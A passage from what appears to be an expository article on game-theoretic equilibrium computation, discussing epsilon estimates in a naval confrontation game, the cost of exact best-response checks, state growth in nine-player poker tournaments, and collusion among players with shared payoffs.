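Using separate values thus reduces ε from 5.47 to 0.90. With these better strategies, the blue ship's expected payoff is −92.8 and each red ship's is 9.7. Given the game's payoffs, red wins about 65% of the time, blue wins 14%, and the remaining 21% of confrontations end in armed conflict, the worst outcome for everyone.

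However, the values of ε are only estimates. Ganzfried points out in *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* that the rule for when to stop looking ahead is not sound, because the result can stay the same for several steps and change later, for instance if an important ending is 50 steps away. An exact check also has to include the rare transitions. With conflict at a total of 100, such a check took 26.55 hours for a blue ship of strength 1, even with the possible first actions divided among several cores. A full check needs eight such calculations, one for each player and strength.

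### Larger games

The most useful result for larger games is the check for games in which private information doesn't last. It gives a reliable ε even if the algorithm that found the strategies has no guarantee, and it only requires solving a one-player problem, which takes polynomial time. The evidence that the algorithms will converge in other games is much weaker, because it comes from one tournament and variants of one naval game.

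The number of states also grows quickly with the number of players. Online tournaments of this kind usually start with nine players holding 1,500 chips each, again 13,500 in total. Even with stacks in multiples of 300, there are 177 million states in which all nine are still playing. The blinds are also much smaller at the start, so stacks would need finer steps, and restricting players to jamming or folding would no longer be reasonable.

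Exact methods have so far handled much simpler games. In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) solves a three-player poker game in under 2.5 seconds, after removing clearly bad actions. But that game has only four cards, one round of betting and a single hand.

Even if ε is small, several players may gain by deviating together. In the naval game, the three red ships have the same payoffs, so they have good reason to plan together. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest treating the ships as one player if they do, and describe the resulting two-player game as zero-sum and therefore much easier to solve. However, both sides lose 200 in an armed conflict, so methods for zero-sum games would not apply directly.
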